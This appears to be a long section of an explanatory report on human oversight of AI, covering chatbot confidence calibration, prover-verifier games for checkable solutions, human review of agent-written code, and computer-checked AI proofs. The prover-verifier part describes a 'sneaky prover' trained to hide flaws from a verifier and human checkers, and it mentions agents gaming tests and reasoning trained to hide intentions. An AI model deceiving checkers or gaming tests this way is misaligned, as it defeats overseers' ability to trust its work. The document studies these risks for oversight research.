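Stated confidence was better at predicting which answers the model would show than which were right, by an average of 0.16 on the discrimination scale. If it were purely an estimate of correctness, it should predict both about equally well. For token probabilities, the average difference was close to zero.

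That difference could have an innocent explanation. If a model withholds every answer it has rated below 70%, its ratings will predict its choices perfectly, regardless of how well they predict whether the answers are right. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that token probabilities could explain, using the four models that answered without reasoning first. In the main version of the test, what remained still predicted which answers the models would withhold (0.64) but not which were right (0.49).

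A stated confidence of "90%" therefore seems to reflect partly how readily the model stands by its answer, independently of the evidence for it. This assumes that token probabilities measure the evidence well, which is less plausible for reasoning models because their uncertainty may lie in the steps before the answer. For those models, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons.

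#### The form of the question

A chatbot's stated confidence also depends on how it is asked. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models are more overconfident about an answer presented as their own than about one presented as the user's. Developers can apply this finding with little effort by putting the answer into the user's message before asking how likely it is to be right.

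Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, short puzzles. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box and is not in the white one, so nobody can tell whether it is in the blue one. There were 300 such puzzles without a definite answer, and the model could express uncertainty in three ways:

| What the model could do | Puzzles on which it was wrongly certain |
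|---|---|
| Complete a sentence, for example with "is" or "might be" | 14% |
| Reply "I don't know" | 27% |
| Rate its confidence from 1 to 5, with 5 counted as certain | 80% |

The 80% may overstate the problem. The rating prompt asked for a score without first asking for an answer, so it is unclear what the model was rating when it gave a "5". The researchers also switched off the model's reasoning. Still, the result suggests that a particular model may be least reliable when it states its confidence in numbers, even though people understand numbers better than words.

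### What "very likely" means in a chatbot's answer

Intelligence agencies could at least define their probability words and ask analysts to follow the definitions. For a chatbot, the meaning of "very likely" depends on how often the answers it labels that way are right.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, estimated this for several models. They first collected the average values that people give to 115 expressions. They then prompted models to use such expressions in their answers, and calculated the values that best fitted which answers were right. These are some of the results for GPT-4o on a set of science questions:

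| Expression | Value to people | Value in GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 92% | 68% |
| Very likely | 85% | 36% |
| Likely | 66% | 0% |
| I think | 63% | 71% |

A reader would trust GPT-4o's "very likely" far too much, and would trust it more than "I think", although "I think" deserves more trust. The exact figures are doubtful, however. "Very likely", "can" and "reasonable to assume" all have a value of exactly 35.5%, which suggests that the estimates rest on few examples, and the 0% for "likely" is hard to take literally. The values also depend on the model and the task, so no single table of meanings could cover all chatbots.

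GPT-4o seems to have a normal definition of these words. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-4o, to give each of 11 expressions of likelihood a number from 0 to 100. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do and gave slightly higher numbers. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people.

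A model can therefore define a word much as people do and still use it differently. A developer who asks the model what it means by "very likely" will get a reassuring answer, but counting how often the answers it calls "very likely" are right is a better test.

### Training a model to word its uncertainty faithfully

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why chatbots sound so sure. Developers train them on human ratings, and people prefer detailed explanations. A model also writes its explanation after committing to an answer, so the explanation tends to support that answer.

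Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, tried to correct this with further training. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, uses the model's own answers to create examples of good wording:

1. Ask the model the same question several times (ten in the experiments) and take one of the answers.
2. Split the answer into separate claims. The researchers skipped this step in practice, because almost all their answers made only one claim.
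3. Calculate the model's confidence in the claim as the share of the other answers that do not contradict it.
4. Choose an expression that people associate with that level of confidence. For example, "likely" covers 55% to 70%, and "very likely" covers 80% to 90%.
5. Rewrite the answer to include the expression.

Suppose one answer names Woody Allen as a film's director, and six of the other nine do not contradict it. The confidence is 67%, so the training example reads "It is likely that Woody Allen directed the film." The researchers repeated this for each of the ten answers to 5,654 questions, then trained the model on the results. They did not need to tell it which answers were right. For each model, creating the examples took 15 hours and training took about two and a half, on a single graphics processor.

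The faithfulness score measures how closely the certainty of the wording matched the consistency of the answers. A perfect match scores 1, and wording unrelated to consistency scores 0.5. One model, the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, scored 0.52 before training. Asking it to express uncertainty raised the score to only 0.58, while training raised it to 0.78. The improvement carried over to two other sets of questions. Accuracy fell slightly, for example from 23.6% to 21.9% on the original set.

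A faithful model can still express high confidence in a false answer. If it gives the same false answer ten times out of ten, the method trains it to call that answer "certain". Faithfulness is therefore closer to Murphy's consistency, the agreement between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgement, than to calibration.

The trained model's wording could also confuse people. When asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, it replied that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley was the director. More than half of its answers on the original set of questions used "impossible" or "almost impossible". These words correctly signal the model's low confidence, but they sound like denials, and a user who wanted a name might prefer "I don't know". The researchers used GPT-5 to judge how certain each answer sounded and checked a sample by hand. They did not test whether users understood the answers or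 made better decisions with them.

A version that predicted a number instead of choosing a word scored 0.81. So unreliable numbers like those from Qwen3-4B are not inevitable, and a chatbot could be trained to predict a number and show it next to its words.

Other researchers are working on alternatives. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) rewrites an answer with expressions that fit a chosen level of confidence, while keeping the answer's meaning. Language models, rather than people, estimate how confident each expression sounds. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) proposes a different training method.

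### Confidence labels on the screen

A developer can also leave the answer's wording unchanged and add a label, such as "85% confident", or links to sources. Researchers call these additions factuality indicators. Warren, Eser and colleagues studied them in interviews, a survey and an experiment (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026).

All eight interviewees wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One person took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

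In the survey of 1,000 American chatbot users, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health or medical advice. Yet asking the chatbot to rate its confidence was among the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the sources.

For the experiment, 5,151 people each looked at a screenshot of one question and answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Some answers were wrong. One gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day for a blood pressure drug, when the correct dose was 100 mg. Most participants also saw an indicator of high or low confidence, as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence in the answer. They then rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5:

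| Answers shown with a confidence indicator | Average accuracy rating |
|---|---|
| High confidence | 3.77 |
| Low confidence | 3.62 |
| Actually right | 3.77 |
| Actually wrong | 3.62 |

Participants barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, much like the users in Steyvers and colleagues' study. The confidence indicators also made barely any difference. People who had just read that the chatbot had low confidence still rated its answer as fairly accurate.

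Each participant saw only one answer, so nobody could learn from experience whether the indicators were reliable. The researchers also assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right. So the experiment shows how strongly people react to an unfamiliar indicator, but not how much a reliable one would help them over months of use.

When the researchers revealed which answers were right, trust in the chatbot fell sharply after a wrong answer, especially if the chatbot had seemed confident. Warren and colleagues suggest that developers may therefore do better to err on the side of low confidence. That would protect the chatbot's reputation, but a confidence level that is deliberately too low is still miscalibrated. If a chatbot gives 70% confidence to answers that are right 90% of the time, a user who needs to check only answers with more than a 20% chance of error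 will check them all unnecessarily.

Their other suggestion, to explain what the score means, does not have this drawback. A label could read "About 85 of every 100 answers with this score are right." This would make clear that the chatbot has not checked the answer. However, the developer would need a record of past answers to show that the figure was true.

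## Training models to give solutions that people can check

A user who cannot rely on a chatbot's stated confidence might check the answer instead, but only if the working is clear enough to follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI showed in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* that training a model for correct answers can make its working harder to follow. Later researchers have built on their attempt to fix this problem.

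### Right answers with unreadable working

The test problems came from school mathematics. In one, Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Aliya is 3. A reader can check in seconds that Shawna is 9 and her father is 45.

The starting model, from the GPT-4 family, had learned from human-written derivations. Its solutions were easy to follow but often wrong. Kirchner and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tried many solutions and a program rewarded those with the right final answer, regardless of the working.

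The model got many more answers right, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became mostly unintelligible, although the final answers were still correct.

To measure the effect on readers, the researchers asked 75 contractors to judge whether solutions from different stages of training were valid. About half of the solutions were wrong. The contractors had 45 seconds per solution and could not use a calculator, scratch paper or outside help. They were slower and less accurate with solutions from later in training. OpenAI's summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on these as on solutions from less heavily trained models. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, which is where an overseer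 most needs to spot mistakes.

### The prover-verifier game

The proposed remedy comes from theoretical computer science. In an interactive proof, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains, a powerful prover makes a claim and a weaker verifier questions it before deciding whether to accept. Anil and colleagues turned this into a game for training neural networks in 2021. The OpenAI version has three players:

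- **The verifier** is a small model, trained with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. It scores each solution on how likely it is to be right.
- **The helpful prover** is a large model that earns rewards for correct solutions with high scores from the verifier.
- **The sneaky prover** is the same large model with an instruction to slip in a subtle flaw. It earns rewards for wrong solutions with high scores.

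The game is meant to produce two properties. Here *x* is a problem, *h*(*x*) is the helpful prover's solution, and *s*(*x*) is a sneaky prover's. The function correct(*x*, *z*) is 1 if solution *z* has the right final answer and 0 if not, and *v*(*x*, *z*) is the verifier's score, from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept).

- **Completeness:** the helpful prover is always right and the verifier always accepts its solutions. For every *x*, correct(*x*, *h*(*x*)) = 1 and *v*(*x*, *h*(*x*)) = 1.
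- **Soundness:** no sneaky prover of the same type can get a wrong solution past the verifier. For every *x* and every such *s*, if correct(*x*, *s*(*x*)) = 0, then *v*(*x*, *s*(*x*)) = 0.

A useful verifier must accept correct solutions and also be sound, meaning that it rejects incorrect ones. Accepting everything or rejecting everything would meet only one of these requirements. Kirchner and colleagues proved that, for idealised players, a verifier can meet both exactly when the game has an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover responds as well as it can. Real models only come close to this, so the researchers looked for a helpful prover that is usually right and a verifier that seldom rejects correct solutions or accepts incorrect ones.

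Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The starting prover writes several solutions to each problem, and a program marks them right or wrong from an answer key.
2. The verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones.
3. The prover practises both roles against this verifier.
4. The prover's new solutions go into the verifier's training material. Both models return to their starting state, and the next round begins at step 2.

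A trick that worked in one round is in the verifier's training material for the next, so the sneaky prover has to find another.

The reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for other attempts at the same problem. An above-average solution earns the difference if it suits the prover's role and loses the same amount if it does not. Any other solution gets −1. Here are four invented solutions with an average score of 2:

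| Solution | Verifier's score | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and convincing | 4 | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong but convincing | 3 | −1 | +1 |
| Right but unconvincing | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | 0 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, a correct solution that fails to convince the verifier gets no more reward than a wrong one. This departs from the theory, which requires every solution that suits the role to get more reward than every solution that does not. The researchers chose this rule because it worked best. When they tried a reward that put correctness first, the helpful and sneaky provers soon wrote in recognisably different styles. The researchers suspect that the verifier then learned to recognise which prover had written a solution instead of looking for errors in it.

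### What changed over the rounds

OpenAI's summary shows the sneaky prover's answers to the problem about Shawna's father. In the first round, the prover correctly calculated that Shawna is 9 but then gave 9 × 5 as 36. In the third, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. The third-round arithmetic is right, so a reader has to compare the working with the question to find the error.

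The verifiers became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues tested them against new sneaky provers trained with three reward schemes. After the first round, none of these provers learned within 8,000 training steps to reliably fool a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size. Verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size took several more rounds to become that robust.

When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become more robust from round to round, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read. When the verifier was only a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable. One solution to the problem about Shawna's father rambled about "useful concepts" and concluded that somebody had paid 385 dollars. The researchers could not rule out that better settings would have helped in both cases.

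The helpful prover became more accurate, and the contractors judged its solutions more accurately and quickly in later rounds. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's and were right much more often. They were still less accurate than those of the model trained only for correct answers, a loss called the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts this loss at about 20 percentage points, with 60% accuracy for the game and 80% for training on correctness alone. According to OpenAI's summary, the game kept half of the improvement from training on correctness alone, which would mean that the starting model got about 40% right.

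### Is the tax worth paying?

An overseer wants few wrong solutions to get through and few right ones to go to waste. Both depend on how often the model is right and how well people check it. Suppose that people misjudge 15% of easily checked solutions and 30% of the others, in line with OpenAI's "nearly twice as many errors". The 15% is invented, and the accuracy figures are Kim and Lee's. For every 100 solutions:

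| Model | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate, hard to check | 56 | 6 | 38 |
| 60% accurate, easy to check | 51 | 6 | 43 |
| 80% accurate, easy to check | 68 | 3 | 29 |

The easily checked model makes twice as many mistakes, but people miss half as large a share of them, so the same number get through. On these figures, an overseer who accepts the lower accuracy gains no protection and has slightly more work to redo. The real comparison may be more favorable to the easily checked model, because people check its solutions faster and because the other model's solutions were hardest to judge on the problems it often got wrong. Even so, a developer cannot justify a loss of accuracy just by showing that people check the solutions better.

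Tests of how well people check solutions should also report the results for right and wrong solutions separately, because someone who accepted every solution from the first model would usually be right, like the forecaster who always wrote "no rain".

Newer models show a weaker version of the tension between accuracy and legibility. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested whether two small models could finish a problem when given the first part of a stronger model's reasoning. They used 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 strong models. The most accurate model ranked second to last in helpfulness to the small models, but the third most accurate ranked first. The overall correlation between accuracy and this helpfulness was −0.39, where −1 would be a perfect trade-off and 0 would be none.

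Shorter reasoning was not always more helpful either. OpenReasoning-32B came second, while Gemma-3-12B, which wrote about an eighth as much, came seventh. A small model may need the steps that a concise solution skips. Roytburg and colleagues used only problems that all 12 strong models had solved, so their ranking is weak evidence of how easily a reader would spot a wrong answer.

### A solver and a translator

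Kim and Lee tried to avoid losing accuracy by dividing the work between two models. They trained one, the solver, only to get answers right. The other, the translator, rewrites the solver's solution so that a small verifier can check it, and must keep the final answer. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested a similar division.

The translator also plays two roles. It argues convincingly for the solver's answer in the faithful role and for a wrong answer in the sneaky role. In the sneaky role, the researchers show it the right answer so that it can avoid giving that answer. The solver is responsible for getting the right answer, so completeness now means only that the verifier accepts a solution if its answer is right.

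Kim and Lee trained small, older models on similar school problems and tested them on 1,024 new ones:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so translation barely reduced accuracy. Dividing the work probably explains only part of the gap between 57.0% and 22.3%. The prover in the ordinary game had to write its checkable solution without reasoning first, which Kim and Lee acknowledge may have been another main cause of its low score.

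They also did not test whether people could check the translations. They observed that the text generally became shorter and better structured, which is encouraging but does not replace a timed test with readers. The combination of high accuracy and easy checking in the third row of the earlier table has therefore not yet been demonstrated.

#### When the solver is wrong

The solver got 43% of the test problems wrong, and the translator had to keep those answers too. Kim and Lee note in their proof that a faithful translator with a wrong answer has the same task as a sneaky one, which is to trick the verifier. Their reward penalised every translation of a wrong answer, but it penalised unconvincing translations more than convincing ones. An overseer therefore cannot treat a clear translation as a sign that the answer is right, and the verifier or the person still has to spot any flaw.

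#### Faithful to the answer or to the reasoning?

"Faithful" here means only that the final answers match. Suppose the solver guessed 45 for the age of Shawna's father because it had seen a similar problem. The translator could write "3 × 3 = 9 and 9 × 5 = 45", and the translation would still count as perfectly faithful.

A solution to a mathematics problem doesn't have to show how the solver found the answer, because a reader can check every step regardless. But some overseers need to know how the model reached its answer. If a programming agent makes a failing test pass, its supervisor may want to know whether it repaired the fault or wrote code that detects the test. A justification written afterwards could hide which of these it did.

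A stricter test would match each step of the translation to the solver's own working. That would still not be enough if the working left out something important, and frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

One advantage of using a separate translator is that it leaves the solver's working unchanged, so overseers who care about the reasoning can consult the original if the translation looks suspicious. Kirchner and colleagues warn that training the working itself to look good could encourage the model to hide its intentions.

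### Known answers, easy problems and a flawed test

Both methods need an answer key during training. Without one, a developer can still reward a prover for convincing the verifier, but a convincing solution may be wrong. Kirchner and colleagues tried this reward and stopped each round once fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were right. They then retrained the verifier on those failures, again using the answer key. This generally made it harder to exploit, and some verifiers eventually withstood all 8,000 training steps. Developers could train models on problems with known answers and hope that the clear style carries over to other problems, but the OpenAI team used only one set of problems, so it could not test this.

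School mathematics is also an easy subject to check. Most adults could solve these problems with a pencil in a few minutes, and they relied on the model's working only because of the 45-second limit. An overseer who could never solve the problem, even with plenty of time, might follow every step of an argument and still not know that its first premise is false. Other judgements, such as recognising a face, are hard to put into words at all.

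The evidence is weakest on whether people can resist deliberate deception. The main human test used only right answers and honest mistakes. An earlier pilot included the sneaky prover's solutions and gave ten contractors a minute for each. The contractors became worse at judging the sneaky solutions as the rounds went on, but they saw the rounds in order over a month, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that practice or fatigue affected the results. If the pilot's result is right, the game made people easier to fool even as it made the verifier harder to fool. This makes sense because only the verifier trained on the sneaky prover's latest tricks.

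People who check solutions sometimes reject right ones and sometimes accept wrong ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* allows for both mistakes and sets a separate limit on each. Most earlier work either used checking to train a model or assumed a reliable checker. Developers can avoid the problem of persuasion when a simple program can check the solution, as with computer-checked proofs. But much AI output, including a great deal of software, still needs a human reviewer.

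### Supervising a programming agent

A programming agent writes code, edits files and runs tests, and a person decides whether to accept the result. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how well people make that decision. They gave 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills six short tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the tests in two. In the other two, it passed the tests but contained a silent defect. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

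In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. The supplied example did not reveal this. A participant could find the defect by entering a charge of 50 and a refund of 50, because the program would give 50 instead of zero.

Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 silent-defect tasks with a recorded outcome. In 34 of the other 43 (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly lower when they missed the defect than when they fixed it.

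Most participants did try to check the code. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far they got:

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed the other two defects by reading and editing the code.)

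The biggest loss came between the first two stages. In 23 tasks, people ran the supplied example again or asked the agent to check its work without saying what to look for. Clearer code might have helped some of them, but a person who never thinks about refunds will not test for them, however readable the program is. In another five tasks, people saw the evidence but did not understand what it meant.

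Some of these cases meet this report's test of oversight failure. One participant told the researchers, "I understood the expected output but not all of the implementation", and accepted the code after running the tests. The participant was responsible for code they could not check, and the tests did not cover the defect. Another participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and did not deserve more effort. This case is closer to that of the warehouse manager who can read the forecast but leaves the barriers in the storeroom.

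Programming skill seemed to matter. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

#### When faster checking is a bad sign

Checking time is a useful measure of legibility only alongside checking accuracy. In the OpenAI study, contractors became both faster and more accurate as the helpful prover improved, so the shorter time was a real gain. In the programming study, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair, but a company that measured only how quickly its programmers approved the agent's work would still have given its highest ratings to the reviews that missed the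 defect.

People's own reports were a poor substitute for either, except for their ratings of thoroughness. They were about as confident when they checked badly as when they checked well, but people who rated themselves as more thorough than usual on a task had generally spent longer on it and were more likely to have fixed the defect.

#### What made people check better

After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were more likely to recognise a defect, though they did not check more often. Practice and knowing that the study contained traps may each explain part of the improvement.

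A visible failure seemed to make people more careful only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the argument that reliable AI makes overseers less vigilant.

Real programmers may do better than these participants, who were working on unfamiliar tasks with nothing at stake. They may also do worse, because real projects are much larger and agents' code is rarely wrong as often as two times in three. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company. These developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some found agents' code hard to review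 and treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct, a shortcut that lets silent defects through.

The same developers also do part of their oversight before there is code to review. They restrict what the agent can do, agree on a plan with it and watch it work. A supervisor who helped write the plan is more likely to know that refunds matter.

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that programming tools should show what a passed test establishes and which requirements nobody has tested. In the billing task, such a tool might display "Refunds: not tested". They have not tried this, but they could use the same tasks, show this information to half of the participants, and compare how many silent defects each group fixed and how long it took.

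## Computer-checked proofs that few people understand

The tests in the programming study covered only part of what the code had to do, but a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, even if nobody understands it. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture in theoretical computer science that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. Both proofs came with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

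Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long and names Claude, the company's AI model, as its only author. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation. Lean had already accepted the proof, but Faisal reports that Anthropic said no mathematician had yet checked it.

### What the proofs show

The permanent of a square table of numbers is the sum of all the products made by multiplying one number from each row, with no two from the same column. *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* (Gil, 2026) uses the example of a table with the rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9. Its six products are 45, 48, 72, 84, 96 and 105, so its permanent is 450. The determinant, which many people learn about at school, uses the same six products but subtracts three of them, which here gives 0.

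For a table with *n* rows and *n* columns, write *a*(*i*, *j*) for the number in row *i* and column *j*. Then:

permanent = sum over all σ of *a*(1, σ(1)) × *a*(2, σ(2)) × … × *a*(*n*, σ(*n*))

Here σ ranges over every ordering of the columns, so a table with 20 rows has about 2.4 billion billion such products. Gaussian elimination finds the determinant of that table in a few thousand operations, but the best known method for the permanent takes roughly 2ⁿ operations for a table with n rows. Valiant conjectured that no fast method for the permanent exists.

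The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the exact definitions in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog that Fortnow shares with Bill Gasarch:

- An algebraic circuit builds a polynomial from variables and constants by adding and multiplying, and can reuse intermediate results.
- VP contains the families of polynomials that have small circuits, meaning that the number of operations grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. (The number of variables and the degree must stay within such a limit too.) The determinant is in VP.
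- VNP contains the polynomials that can be written as a sum of copies of a VP polynomial, one for each way of setting some extra variables to 0 or 1. The permanent is in VNP, and if it were also in VP, so would be everything else in VNP.

Anthropic's proof shows that a circuit for the permanent of a table with *n* rows needs at least 2 to the power of *c* × (log *n*)^(4/3) operations, where *c* is a constant. OpenAI's proof gives a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. If *c* were 1 and the logarithm had base 2, Anthropic's bound would be *n*² for 256 rows, *n*³ for 134 million rows and *n*¹⁰ for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rows. The exponent keeps growing, so no fixed power of *n* is enough for every table, and the permanent is therefore not in VP.

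This bound is very low for tables of any practical size. It is still a big advance, because nobody in more than forty years had proved that the permanent needs more than about *n*² log *n* operations, according to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

### What Lean checks and what people still have to read

Leonardo de Moura developed the first version of Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer code was correct, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). A user writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in Lean's programming language. Lean checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results, and rejects the proof if any step does not. The check is the same whoever wrote the proof and however they found it. Anthropic's Lean proof is about 73,000 lines long and OpenAI's is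 about 440,000.

Lean cannot check whether the theorem it has verified is the one people meant. As 新智元 points out, a person still has to check that the Lean theorem matches the one in the paper, that no assumption is missing and that nobody has changed a definition.

Lean would expose some mistakes of this kind by rejecting every attempted proof. For example, in number systems where 1 + 1 = 0, adding and subtracting are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. A formal statement that the permanent is hard to compute in every number system would therefore be false.

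Mistakes that make a theorem too easy are more dangerous. Suppose someone defined VP as the polynomials with circuits of at most *n* operations. The permanent depends on all *n*² numbers in the table, and *n* operations cannot combine that many. Lean would accept a very short, valid proof that the permanent is not in "VP", but the theorem would be worthless because the definition is wrong.

To rule this out, a person has to read the theorem and the definitions it uses, which are usually a small fraction of the whole. Two separate proofs also help, because if one company had got a definition wrong, the other's result would still hold.

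How much there is to read depends on the subject. Fortnow's *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that theorems about what a computer can do quickly are laborious to formalise. In one classic proof, a step Fortnow had thought too obvious to mention was very complicated to write in Lean. The definitions of VP and VNP involve only adding and multiplying, which should make them easier to state and check.

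Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, cites a paper from before the VP ≠ VNP proofs in which Alexander Bastounis, Fabian Circelli and Anders Hansen argue that a Lean formalisation does not correspond to the proof in ordinary language. If both versions state the same theorem, the mismatch does not make the theorem doubtful, since the Lean version proves it. But nobody reads the argument that Lean checked, and people who study the ordinary-language proof may be learning an argument with a gap.

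Aaronson is impatient with critics who seize on small deviations of this sort, and holds that Lean certifies proofs to a much higher standard than journals demand. Journals set a modest standard for very technical work. Fortnow noted in Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025) that mathematics has long, specialised proofs and few qualified referees willing to check them carefully.

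### How mathematicians responded

Fortnow called VP ≠ VNP the most important result of the year in computational complexity "for now". Tom Gur of Cambridge told New Scientist that it went far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques, 张 (2026) reported in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* for China's Science and Technology Daily. According to the 3 December column of *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, the finding for now mostly interests complexity theorists.

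They were all more interested in what the result means for P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, than in whether the proofs were correct. Many experts had expected to have to prove VP ≠ VNP before P ≠ NP. Aaronson's confidence that P ≠ NP rose from 95% to 96%, and he wondered whether a proof might come within days or a year. Fortnow also believes that P ≠ NP but does not expect to live to see a proof (Computational Complexity, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, 2026). Lean can settle whether a theorem is true, but experts who accept the theorem may still disagree about what will follow.

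Theorists have also had to change how they judge one another, because a name on a paper no longer shows that the person understands the proof. In *How Will We Judge?*, another post on Computational Complexity, Fortnow recommends guidelines from a group of theory faculty. The faculty want hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any earlier ones, and to test more thoroughly whether the candidate understands them, for example in a blackboard talk.

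STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires each submission for 2027 to include a video of an author explaining the work. The video is a weaker test of understanding than a talk with questions, because an author could rehearse an explanation that an AI had written. But at least one person has to try to explain each result.

### Working out why a proof works

A person can check every step of a proof without understanding it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a graduate student on a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad, until every step seemed right. When Fortnow began to present it, the supervisor, Michael Sipser, asked for the intuition instead of the details. "I had nothing," Fortnow writes. Fortnow gained the intuition years later, when writing a different proof of the same result with a colleague.

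Long before AI wrote proofs, mathematicians also accepted results they did not understand. Fortnow gave up on fully understanding several famous proofs and trusted the authors and other readers. In those cases, though, at least the authors knew why the proofs worked.

Fortnow and Aaronson each describe the VP ≠ VNP proofs in a few sentences. According to Fortnow, Anthropic's proof splits into two cases, one handled by comparing matrix ranks and the other by diagonalization, an old technique for constructing something that differs from every item on a list. Aaronson, who prefaces his description with "From what little I understand so far", thinks both companies' proofs first compress something and then diagonalize.

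Mathematicians made a fuller attempt to digest an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. OpenAI released the proof in October 2026, along with hundreds of other results. Aaronson's *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category* quotes a message from Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, calling the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". Moshkovitz then spent weeks on the proof with an OpenAI model and several colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who had made the conjecture. By the end of October, Moshkovitz could explain the proof in a two-hour talk, which identified the main innovation and some smaller ideas that could be useful elsewhere.

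The amount that people have to work with varies a great deal between computer-checked proofs:

| Result | Lean proof | What people can read |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million lines | Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of 1995 |
| VP ≠ VNP (Anthropic) | 73,000 lines | Claude's 70-page paper |
| Unique Games Conjecture | Released with the paper | A paper that experts find very hard to read, and Moshkovitz's talks |
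| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million lines | No paper with the release |

People had understood the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for decades before Claude translated it into Lean, as Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes. This is the reverse of the usual order for AI results. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is at the other extreme. Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who proved it with Claude, put the length of a written version at 60,000 pages.

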